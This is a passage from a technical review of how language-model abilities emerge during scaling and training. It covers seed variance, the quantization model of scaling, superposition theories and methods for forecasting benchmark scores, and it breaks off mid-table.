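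Larger models may learn these patterns sooner because they have more heads. In experiments on artificial tasks with a known correct pattern, adding heads consistently helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. Extra layers helped on one task but made another much harder to learn, so size alone doesn't determine the result.

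### How much of the timing is random

Basic skills appear at much less random times than harder ones. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released models trained from nine extra seeds for each of the five Pythia sizes. Whatever their size or seed, the models began to give non-random answers after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, roughly when induction heads form.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when induction heads appear. The number of updates needed falls as the 0.47 power of batch size and the 0.59 power of the length of the training passages, so doubling the length cuts the number by about a third. The formula fitted the data closely across three seeds.

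Measurements inside a model can sometimes give warning of a jump. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports tests on five original Pythia runs, in three sizes, all of which learned to copy random sequences at about 2.1 billion tokens. At the previous checkpoint, 1.07 billion tokens, repeating a sequence lowered the loss by only 0.022 nats, compared with 9.7 nats at the next one. But copying needs attention heads that attend to the previous token, and by 1.07 billion tokens these heads had already reached about ten times their starting score. In four of the five runs, this signal came earlier than any warning from the loss, even with the loss threshold chosen in hindsight.

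Such a warning is possible only when researchers know which mechanism to watch. Zucchet and colleagues point out that researchers can usually identify it only after a skill has appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a model's internals and its behaviour need not change at the same time. It also notes that an ability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time, so tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the finished model.

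### Curves with one run per size

The curves for GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM that led to the 2022 claims have one run at each size. If success is partly random, such curves can be misleading. In the simplified example above, the four model sizes have chances of success of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. With one run at each size, there is a 54 percent chance of a single clean jump from failure to success, a 39 percent chance that some model fails after a smaller one has succeeded, and an 8 percent chance that all four fail or all four succeed. When there is a clean jump, it falls between the second and third sizes less than half the time.

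But luck probably doesn't explain the best-known jumps. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla all rose above chance on MMLU within the same range of compute. Three separate model families would be unlikely to do this unless success was rare at the bottom of that range and very common at the top. Randomness matters more for claims about exactly where a threshold lies, and for abilities seen in only one model family.

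Evidence on how much ordinary benchmark scores vary between seeds is mixed:

| Study | Models | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten seeds each | Accuracy mostly consistent; two unusual runs, both with sudden spikes in the loss |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, ten seeds | Standard deviation of 0.1 points on HellaSwag, 0.5 on GSM8K and 1.8 on HumanEval, a programming test |

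*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds, even when the training text and its order were the same. By contrast, three 3-billion-parameter models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. That paper's main experiments used only one run for each setup because more would have cost too much.

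A benchmark average can be stable across training runs even if individual skills are partly random, because it can combine many skills that different runs learn at different times. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers from two runs of the same model with different random seeds. The runs had similar scores but often got different questions right, and their answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

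Nobody has tested directly whether frontier models succeed or fail at random in this way. The largest models that these studies trained in repeated runs were the ten 7-billion-parameter models. Each took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/4,300 of the compute for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. They also still scored at chance on standard MMLU, so they couldn't have shown a split between success and failure on that test. Baherwani and colleagues don't settle whether their findings apply to models with more than a billion parameters or to more sophisticated skills. Frontier models should copy simple text reliably in every run. Skills that a model can only just learn might still depend on the seed, but a developer that trains its largest model once has no second run to compare.

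## The view that many small jumps add up to a smooth curve

A language model could learn thousands of skills abruptly and still show a smooth average loss, as long as the jumps came at different times and each affected only a few tokens. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory that derives the scaling law from these jumps.

### Knowledge in discrete units

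Michaud and colleagues call the units of knowledge quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A unit might be a fact, a method such as addition, or some other basic skill. The theory assumes that a network either has a unit or lacks it. It also assumes that networks learn the most useful units first, so a larger network has all the units of a smaller one plus more. Finally, it assumes that the use of units follows a power law, so a few units help to predict a large share of tokens and many others rarely help.

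Number the units from the most used to the least used. In the simplest version of the theory, each token depends on a single unit, and the share of tokens that depend on unit k is:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α determines how quickly use declines down the list, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that the loss on a token is b before the network learns the relevant unit and a afterwards. With the first n units, the average loss is:

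L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, an integral closely approximates the sum, which gives:

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

This is a power law plus a floor, the same form as a scaling law with an irreducible loss. The table shows how little each unit contributes if α is 0.35 and learning a unit lowers the loss on its own tokens by 4 nats.

| Units learned | Tokens that use the latest unit | Fall in average loss from that unit (nats) | Loss still above the floor (nats) |
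|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,700 | 0.002 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 0.0001 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.000005 | 0.13 |

The thousandth unit greatly improves the network's predictions on the tokens that depend on it, but lowers the average loss by only 0.0001 nats. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, changing the random seed moved the loss by about twenty times as much.

### From units to parameters and tokens

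Michaud and colleagues derive a scaling law for model size by assuming that every unit takes up the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters then has room for N/c units, so the loss above the floor falls as N^−α.

For training text, they assume that a network needs to see some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a unit. In D tokens, unit k comes up about D × p_k times. The last unit the network can learn is the one for which this equals τ:

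D × p_n = τ, so n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

L − a ∝ n^−α ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

The exponent for data is smaller than the one for parameters because each additional unit is rarer and takes more text to learn. With α = 0.35, a network with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many units, which cuts the loss above the floor by 55 percent. Ten times the text has enough examples to teach only 5.5 times as many units, which cuts it by 45 percent. The data exponent is the same when a network sees each token only once, provided that the number of training steps needed to learn a unit is inversely proportional to how often it appears.

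The theory also suggests that a test score should rise sharply if the task depends on one unit, or on several that are close together in the order of learning, and gradually if the units are far apart. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a new ability by estimating how often the training text calls for it, though they did not try this.

### Parity tasks with built-in jumps

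To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset from 500 small puzzles. Each puzzle gives the network a string of 100 zeros and ones, plus a marker that identifies the puzzle. The network has to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. It has to learn these positions from examples, and finding only two of them doesn't help. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law with α = 0.4.

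The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common puzzles. The average loss over all 500 puzzles fell smoothly as a power law, whether the researchers increased network size, data or training time.

The measured exponents did not exactly match the theory. For training time, the theory predicted an exponent of 0.29, but the measured one was 0.45. The theory assumes that the time needed to learn a puzzle grows in direct proportion to the puzzle's rarity, but it grew more slowly, as rarity to the 0.81 power. This explains only part of the gap, because using the slower growth in the theory's formula raises the predicted exponent to about 0.35.

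The experiment shows that many jumps can produce a smooth power law. But it can't show that language works the same way, because the researchers chose puzzles that a network can't partly solve and set the frequencies of those puzzles to follow a power law.

### Sharp and gradual tokens in language models

Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence in language by measuring the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on one unit. On most tokens the loss fell gradually over several sizes. The researchers borrow terms from genetics and call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic. They assume that a gradual improvement comes from many units that each help a little.

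The theory is hard to refute, since enough small jumps can add up to any gradual curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops may also come from the random seeds, because there was only one training run at each size.

They then looked for the units. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which the token would push the model's parameters during training. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that these tokens probably rely on the same part of the network. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the tokens all continued a numbered sequence, though the numbers differed.

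If the groups correspond to units, their sizes should follow the theory's power law. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia's loss, so they expected a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. They found about −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the parity puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

The measurement is too imprecise to constrain α much. The exponent of 0.083 is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues got from a formula without a floor. But the theory has a floor, and fits that include one give an α of about 0.35. The expected slope would then be −1.35, which is also consistent with the measurement.

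### The test against Chinchilla

The Chinchilla formula provides a stricter test because it has separate exponents for parameters and data. Under the theory, the data exponent should equal α/(α+1), where α is the parameter exponent.

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Predicted exponent for data | Fitted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

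The original fit was fairly close to the prediction, but the corrected fit is about five standard errors away. The corrected exponent for data is also slightly larger than the one for parameters, while under the theory it must be smaller. Before the correction appeared, Michaud and colleagues had compared published exponents and judged them too messy to settle the matter.

The theory also implies that the best use of compute is to train on just enough text to teach the network as many units as it has room for. Model size should then grow as C^(1/(2+α)), or C^0.43 if α is 0.35, and the best number of tokens per parameter would rise by about 40 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. The studies compared earlier put the exponent for model size between 0.45 and 0.58, and even an exponent of 0.45 gives a rise of only 26 percent.

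These results are stronger evidence against the theory's account of how networks learn from data than against the idea of discrete units. A different rule for how long each unit takes to learn would give a different exponent.

### Skills that wait their turn

A group that included Michaud later proposed such a rule in *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small network on two parity puzzles, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer puzzle only after it had finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

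Their explanation depends on the optimiser. In plain gradient descent, a skill that comes up a tenth as often produces a tenth of the gradient and takes about ten times as long to learn. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps. In an extreme version, every parameter moves by a fixed amount and the gradient determines only the direction. The common skill has the larger gradient, which determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned that skill. That gradient then shrinks to almost nothing, and the network takes full-sized steps towards learning the rarer skill. In simulations with this extreme optimiser, the rarer skill took about twice as long to learn as the common one, no matter how rare it was. Adam's results fell between those of this optimiser and plain gradient descent.

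If skills are learned one after another and each takes the same time, the time needed to learn n skills is proportional to n. The loss then falls with the same exponent for data as for parameters. A parameter exponent α of 0.35 therefore predicts a data exponent of 0.35, which is within one standard error of the refitted value of 0.37. Liu and colleagues point out this agreement but do not claim that the domino model fully describes how networks scale.

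Networks learn skills strictly one after another only if each skill is much more common than the next. With α = 0.35, the first skill comes up only 2.5 times as often as the second, and the hundredth only about 1 percent more often than the next. In the simulations, skills followed one another strictly only when their frequencies fell steeply, and even then mainly for the first few skills. When the researchers trained real networks on the 500 parity puzzles, the exponents for the best optimiser settings tended to lie between the two theories' predictions.

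Liu and colleagues also tried a more detailed model in which each skill is a direction in the space of parameters. When there are more skills than dimensions, the directions overlap, and progress on one skill can help or harm another. They gave this model 1,000 skills with frequencies proportional to 1/k, roughly as word frequencies are. The loss fell with an exponent of about 0.34 for parameters, close to Chinchilla's. Under the original theory, these frequencies correspond to α = 0 and an exponent of zero. The detailed model matches Chinchilla better because it lets a network learn part of a skill, while the original theory assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it.

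### Abrupt changes inside training

The formation of induction heads, which continue repeated text, causes a bump in the average loss. Olsson and colleagues note that this is the only part of training where the loss curve does not flatten steadily. The model gains more than 75 percent of its eventual ability to use earlier text in this short period, which in large models is perhaps 1 or 2 percent of training.

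The quantization model allows for a visible bump, because the first few units affect many tokens. With the numbers used in the first table, the tenth unit would lower the average loss by about 0.05 nats. However, in the theory, learning a unit never raises the loss on any token, while induction heads made some predictions worse. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the language model got better at completing "Dursleys" where the name had already appeared in the text. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

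A network may learn parts of a task well before its loss drops suddenly. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a graph. On six of them, the best loss at each compute budget barely improved over a wide range and then fell quickly. Simple classifiers could often read intermediate results, such as the carried digit in a sum, from the network's internal values while the loss was still nearly flat.

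To see whether the network used this information, Naidu and colleagues erased it. Without the carried digit, the loss on 16-bit addition rose from almost zero to 0.03, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference. This shows that the carried digit matters to a network that can already add, but not that the early version of the feature caused the later drop in loss. Some early features also faded after the drop, perhaps because the network had found another way to represent them. The results suggest that a skill that looks all-or-nothing in the loss can have several parts that a network acquires at different times.

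A loss curve that looks smooth may also contain hidden jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tracked the loss on each token separately and estimated how much of each change in it came from the network's movement in a particular direction in parameter space. They then grouped tokens whose curves changed in similar ways at similar times.

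On three-digit addition, ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not identify sums that involved carrying. Only 51 percent of the tokens in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97 percent when the researchers used the curves for separate directions. They repeated the analysis on a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" came after the first clause of a sentence.

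These groups are good evidence that a network learns different skills at different times, but the evidence that it learns them abruptly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, but a gentle curve has such a point too. Their count of hidden breakthroughs therefore measures how late the changes came, not how steep they were. The evidence for steepness comes from the shapes of the plotted curves. A sudden gain in one direction can also coincide with a loss in another, so the model's predictions may change more gradually than any one curve suggests.

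### Smooth scaling without discrete skills

Another theory explains the power law without any jumps. A network represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its internal values. The number of these values is the network's width, m, and at most m directions can be at right angles to one another. Language models have a width of a few thousand at most but need to represent more than 50,000 tokens, as well as more abstract concepts. They do this through superposition, giving features overlapping directions, so when one feature is active, the network also picks up a faint false signal from the others.

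Liu, Liu and Gore argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that this interference produces the scaling law. When many directions are spread evenly through m dimensions, the square of the overlap between two of them averages about 1/m. In their model the extra loss is proportional to this square, so doubling the width m halves the extra loss. A wider network represents the same features as a narrower one, but more clearly.

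They tested the argument on small networks that compress a list of features into a shorter list of m numbers and then reconstruct it. They controlled how much the features overlapped by adjusting weight decay. With little overlap, the networks kept the common features and dropped the rest. The loss then depended on how often the dropped features came up, and followed a power law only if the frequencies did, which is essentially the quantization model. With strong overlap, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line, though a very steep power law made it fall faster.

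Liu, Liu and Gore studied four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that the loss above a floor was proportional to 1/width^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. The average squared overlap between vectors in the models' final layers also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width. For Chinchilla, they inferred α = 0.88 ± 0.06.

This match is encouraging but indirect evidence. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the measurements cover only the final layer and treat each token as a feature. They therefore do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The small networks have no transformer layers, and Liu, Liu and Gore did not study scaling with data.

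*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to training. In it, small networks without superposition learned features one after another, at a rate that depended on the data. With superposition they learned all the features in parallel, and for much of training the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to time, whatever the data. That is an exponent near 1, far from the 0.28 and 0.37 fitted to Chinchilla's data. The networks also used squared error, whereas language models use cross-entropy.

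*Neural Scaling Universality* gives a separate explanation for learning from data. A language model converts its internal scores into probabilities using the softmax function. As the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, the gradients shrink in a way that makes the loss fall as a power law with exponent one third, both in training time and, roughly, in the amount of training text. For model size, the paper combines the 1/m law for width with a similar law for depth. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, which is the cube of width if the network keeps its proportions, so the exponent for parameters is also one third. Both predictions are within two standard errors of the refitted Chinchilla exponents, a better match than the original quantization model's.

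### What would tell the theories apart

The theories' predictions differ most clearly when the data changes. Suppose a researcher trained the same networks on text in which rare skills were rarer, so that α rose from 0.35 to 0.5. Under the quantization model, a tenfold increase in parameters would cut the loss above the floor by 68 percent instead of 55 percent. If interference drives the loss, the reduction would stay at about 54 percent, and only the constant in front of the power law would change. On ordinary text the two predictions are almost the same, so a good fit to existing models can't show which theory is right.

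Existing results are mixed on whether scaling laws come from the structure of the data. Barkeshli and colleagues got a power law in the loss from random walks with no power law in the data, so at least some scaling laws don't need the data to have one. Cagnetta and colleagues, however, used the statistics of language to predict exponents when text is limited. *Neural Scaling Universality* suggests that both could be right, with the data determining the exponent early in training and softmax later.

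A second experiment would train models of closely spaced sizes, with many seeds at each size, and track the tokens on which the loss seems to drop suddenly. If the network learns discrete units, the runs should split into those that have the unit and those that don't. If interference is the main limit, the loss on these tokens should decline gradually in every run. A split would not rule out superposition, because a network could represent all its features at once, with some interference, and still learn abruptly how to use them, as it seems to do with induction heads.

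Researchers could also vary width while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The simple quantization model uses only the parameter count, while the interference theory predicts that a narrow, deep network should have more overlap between features and therefore a higher loss from that overlap. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape hardly matters does not settle the question, because a wider network of the same size has fewer layers, and the effects of width and depth can offset each other. *Neural Scaling Universality* estimates that the ratio of width to depth can range from about 20 to 180 with less than a 5 percent increase in the loss above the floor. A useful test would need to use more extreme shapes and measure whether the overlap between features predicts the change in loss.

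## Whether benchmark scores can be predicted from loss

The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 2.00 nats for Gopher and about 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of just over 1 percent. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but the two models tied on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

If MMLU scores rose linearly as loss fell between these two models, an error of 0.01 nats in the forecast loss would move the forecast score by about 3 points. This figure is rough because the models also differed in their optimiser and other details. A forecaster needs a precise estimate of the loss and an estimate of how each test's score depends on it.

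Whether a sudden jump can be predicted depends on its cause. If the scoring method causes the jump, researchers who know how the underlying probabilities improve should be able to predict when the score will rise. If the jump comes from a loss threshold or from luck with the random seed, results from small models may be of little use for predicting it.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast of a test score. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company registered predictions for the programming test HumanEval before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then fitted a power law relating the smaller models' average log pass rate (the pass rate is the share of attempted programs that work) to their compute, and extended it to GPT-4's compute.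 The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate.

The forecast covered a gap in compute of about a thousandfold. But OpenAI limits its claim to problems for which it could accurately estimate the pass rates of several smaller models. Those models already solved the problems some of the time.

The report also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, whose earlier trend did not continue. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, which is why the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, had included it. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so a prediction made by extending the earlier trend would have been badly wrong.

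### Forecasting in two steps

Many forecasters first predict a loss and then convert it into a score. They usually replace the pretraining loss with the loss on the correct answers to the test, since this measures the task itself. The first step fits a power law that relates this loss to training compute. The second fits an S-shaped curve that relates the loss to accuracy:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

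Here L is the loss on the correct answer, b is the score for guessing, and a is the most a model can gain above b. L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used this method to forecast multiple-choice scores for Llama 3.

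There is good evidence that the loss on correct answers is predictable. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared it with the loss on ordinary text, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They found that a power law connects the two once each has its own floor subtracted:

loss on answers − floor for answers = K × (loss on text − floor for text)^κ

K and κ are fitted constants. The relationship held for transformers and for Mamba, a different type of network. It also held on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, for a Mamba model that never scored above chance. Similarly, LaMDA's loss on some BIG-Bench answers had fallen while its scores stayed flat.

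The second step is harder, because scores near chance contain almost no information about the rest of the curve. The table gives two invented curves for a four-option test, both with k = 10. One levels off at 95 percent and the other at 45 percent.

| Loss on the correct answer (nats) | Score, curve that levels off at 95% | Score, curve that levels off at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
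| 1.2 | 28.3% | 28.0% |
| 1.0 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| 0.8 | 76.2% | 43.1% |
| 0.6 | 91.7% | 44.7% |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.2 could not tell these curves apart. On a test of 1,000 questions, the sampling error at that score is about 1.4 points, several times the difference between the curves. Assuming the curve ends near 100 percent would remove this ambiguity, but the developer would still have to estimate the midpoint and steepness from scores that have barely changed.

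### How wrong options weaken the link

On multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced each step in calculating a score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). First, the log-probability of the correct answer is converted to a probability. That probability is then divided by the total probability of all the listed options, and the question is marked right if the correct option has the largest share.

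For each question, the researchers measured how closely the score at each stage of its calculation correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40 percent when the calculation included the wrong options, and fell further when answers were marked right or wrong. The Brier score, which changes gradually with the probabilities, did not restore the correlation because it also depends on the wrong options. A continuous metric can therefore remove a jump without making the score easier to predict.

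A model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if it splits the rest evenly, but wrong if it puts the other 0.6 on a single option. A larger model can also miss a question that a smaller one got right. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and a tempting wrong answer 0.005, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is 1.4 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together with compute, but for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

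These correlations are for single questions, but forecasters usually want to predict an average. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't simply cancel out, because each answer is marked either right or wrong. Averaging still seems to help. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites several studies in which combined scores over a set of tasks were more predictable than accuracy on many individual tasks. The problem is therefore most serious for forecasts of a single ability.

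### How often simple trends hold

To check how common predictable scores are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined how scores on 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested in 2024 changed with the loss on ordinary text. On 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, the score improved smoothly and followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The scores on the other 28 fell into five groups: those that got worse, those that changed direction, those too noisy to use, those with no trend, and "breakthrough" scores that rose suddenly.

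The figure of 39 percent measures how well one form of curve describes existing results. It is a good reason not to assume that a trend exists, but it is not the share of abilities that could ever be forecast. A breakthrough curve fails this test even if an S-shaped formula would fit it well. Some of the irregular results also reflect the design of the experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten of the tasks with results from a second set of models and found different patterns on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first set but improved cleanly in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, had no visible trend in the second set because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

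### Falling scores and curves with breaks

Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, is especially hard to forecast because it can reverse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on some tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, scores fall at first and then recover in larger models. This could happen if a tempting wrong answer gains probability faster than the right one at first, but the right answer later overtakes it. The overall loss could improve throughout. The pattern could also fit an earlier explanation, that the chance of a training run succeeding changes, and researchers have not established which explanation applies to which task.

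One response is to fit a formula that can bend. Caballero and colleagues proposed such a formula in 2023, known as a broken neural scaling law. With one bend, it relates a score Q to compute C as follows:

Q = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The part after a is a power law whose exponent is −c₀ when compute is far below d and −(c₀ + c₁) when it is far above. The constant f controls how gradual the change is. The formula fits a curve with a break well if there are models on both sides of the break. If every model lies below d, the data cannot determine d or c₁, and many different extrapolations fit equally well.

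### Predicting scores directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that the two-step method performs poorly because errors in the first step grow in the second. They leave out the loss and fit accuracy to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The simple p^L model also gives this form if the loss on each answer token falls as a power of compute. The curve is S-shaped, without any break. With an exponent of 0.2, for example, models that each use ten times the compute of the last might score 25.1, 26.3, 30.9, 40.0, 52.2 and 64.5 percent on a four-option test.

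The team ran 130 experiments, training models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens from a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to models trained at 20 tokens per parameter with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then tested it by predicting the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on the GSM8K word problems. The formula with a bend had an average error of 2.5 points, and each formula was more accurate on six of the benchmarks. In a separate summary of the errors, the direct formula's average was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

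This result is much more encouraging than the 39 percent, but the two are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used a curve that can start flat, trained larger models, and chose popular benchmarks. They accept that mixed or all-or-nothing tasks, such as some in BIG-Bench, could still improve in sudden jumps. Their training text also included a lot of code and mathematics. Models trained instead on the web pages of C4 scored at chance on the code and mathematics tests, so a law fitted to one mixture can't be used for another.

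The team also fitted the direct law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because noise in lower scores distorted the fit. In the invented series above, that rule would remove the first two models. Each benchmark had a level of compute below which the forecasts became unreliable. The formula therefore predicts how far a score will climb after it has started to rise, and 6.7 times the compute is a fairly short extrapolation.

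### A neural network that forecasts scores

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead of choosing a formula. It learned from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, which gave 9,504 curves of accuracy over time. The network uses a new model's scores from the first 20 percent of training, along with the probability that the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, to predict its scores for the remaining 80 percent.

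The network's mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The network also did better on model families it had not been trained on, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that is only partly a transformer. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the S-shaped curves.

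About nine-tenths of the improvement came from the flexible method and the record of earlier scores, and the rest came from the token probabilities. Adding the average loss instead of the token probabilities did not help, which suggests that averaging loses information that matters for individual tasks.

An error of 2 points is less impressive on tests where scores hardly change. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.9 for always predicting the average score from the training data. MMLU probably has a large influence on the overall figure too, since the count of 66 matches its 57 subjects plus the nine other main tests. The network also forecasts the rest of a run from its beginning, which is easier than forecasting a larger model whose training hasn't started. Hu and colleagues don't report separate results for runs whose scores began at chance and later rose sharply,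 so the average error doesn't show whether the network would have predicted a jump.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Developers may be able to choose between two model designs by comparing their losses, without predicting benchmark scores. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. If so, a design that reaches every loss with less compute would also reach every ability with less compute.

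The argument relies mainly on Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who changed one feature of training at a time. Switching from a transformer to Mamba, or changing the model's size, the optimiser or the length of the training passages, barely moved the curve relating loss on text to loss on correct answers. Changing the tokeniser usually had a minor effect, while changing the training text moved the curve substantially. However, they measured loss on correct answers, not accuracy, and the multiple-choice study shows that a finding about one may not hold for the other.

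*Small-Scale Experiments* adds a limited check on accuracy itself. The researchers trained two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a steady range. On several easy tests, including the easier half of ARC, both versions followed the same curve of accuracy against loss. The models had at most 134 million parameters, so the researchers needed tests on which models that small score above chance. Du and colleagues' earlier results are better evidence at larger scale, because models of up to 32 billion parameters followed shared curves. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* gives a practical example from choosing a batch size. Where the task results formed a clear curve, the best batch size for the tasks was nearly the same as the best for loss, although the task scores were noisier.

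Even with fixed data, extrapolating the loss requires care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, on models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. They could not recover a scaling law from the best of 4 or 16 combinations at each size. The law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Separate estimates then agreed near the measured points but gave very different values for the irreducible loss, so forecasts far beyond those points diverged.

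Loss is a poor guide to benchmark scores when models are trained on different text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models seemed to do better when the researchers measured loss on C4 text, but the C4 models seemed better when they measured it on computer code. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested 18 reasoning models from six families, which differed in both pretraining and later training. The models' ranking by loss on web text agreed only weakly with their ranking on six hard benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.36.

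Loss should predict benchmark scores more reliably when models train on the same text, and Gopher and Chinchilla trained on nearly the same mixture. For each benchmark, a single curve relating loss to score could fit both models, and it could be steep for MMLU and flat for PIQA. The 7.6-point difference on MMLU is therefore consistent with the idea that equal loss means equal ability, because a small difference in loss can produce a large difference in score where the curve is steep.

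### Forecasting a take-off before it happens

The hardest case is a test on which every existing model still scores at chance. The second step of a two-step forecast can't be fitted to such models, because their scores contain no information about the curve above chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast the point at which scores begin to rise. The table compares their starting point with those of the more successful forecasts.

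| Forecast | Increase in compute | Error | Scores available when the forecast was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on HumanEval | About 1,000 times | Very small on the group shown | Smaller models already solved some of the problems |
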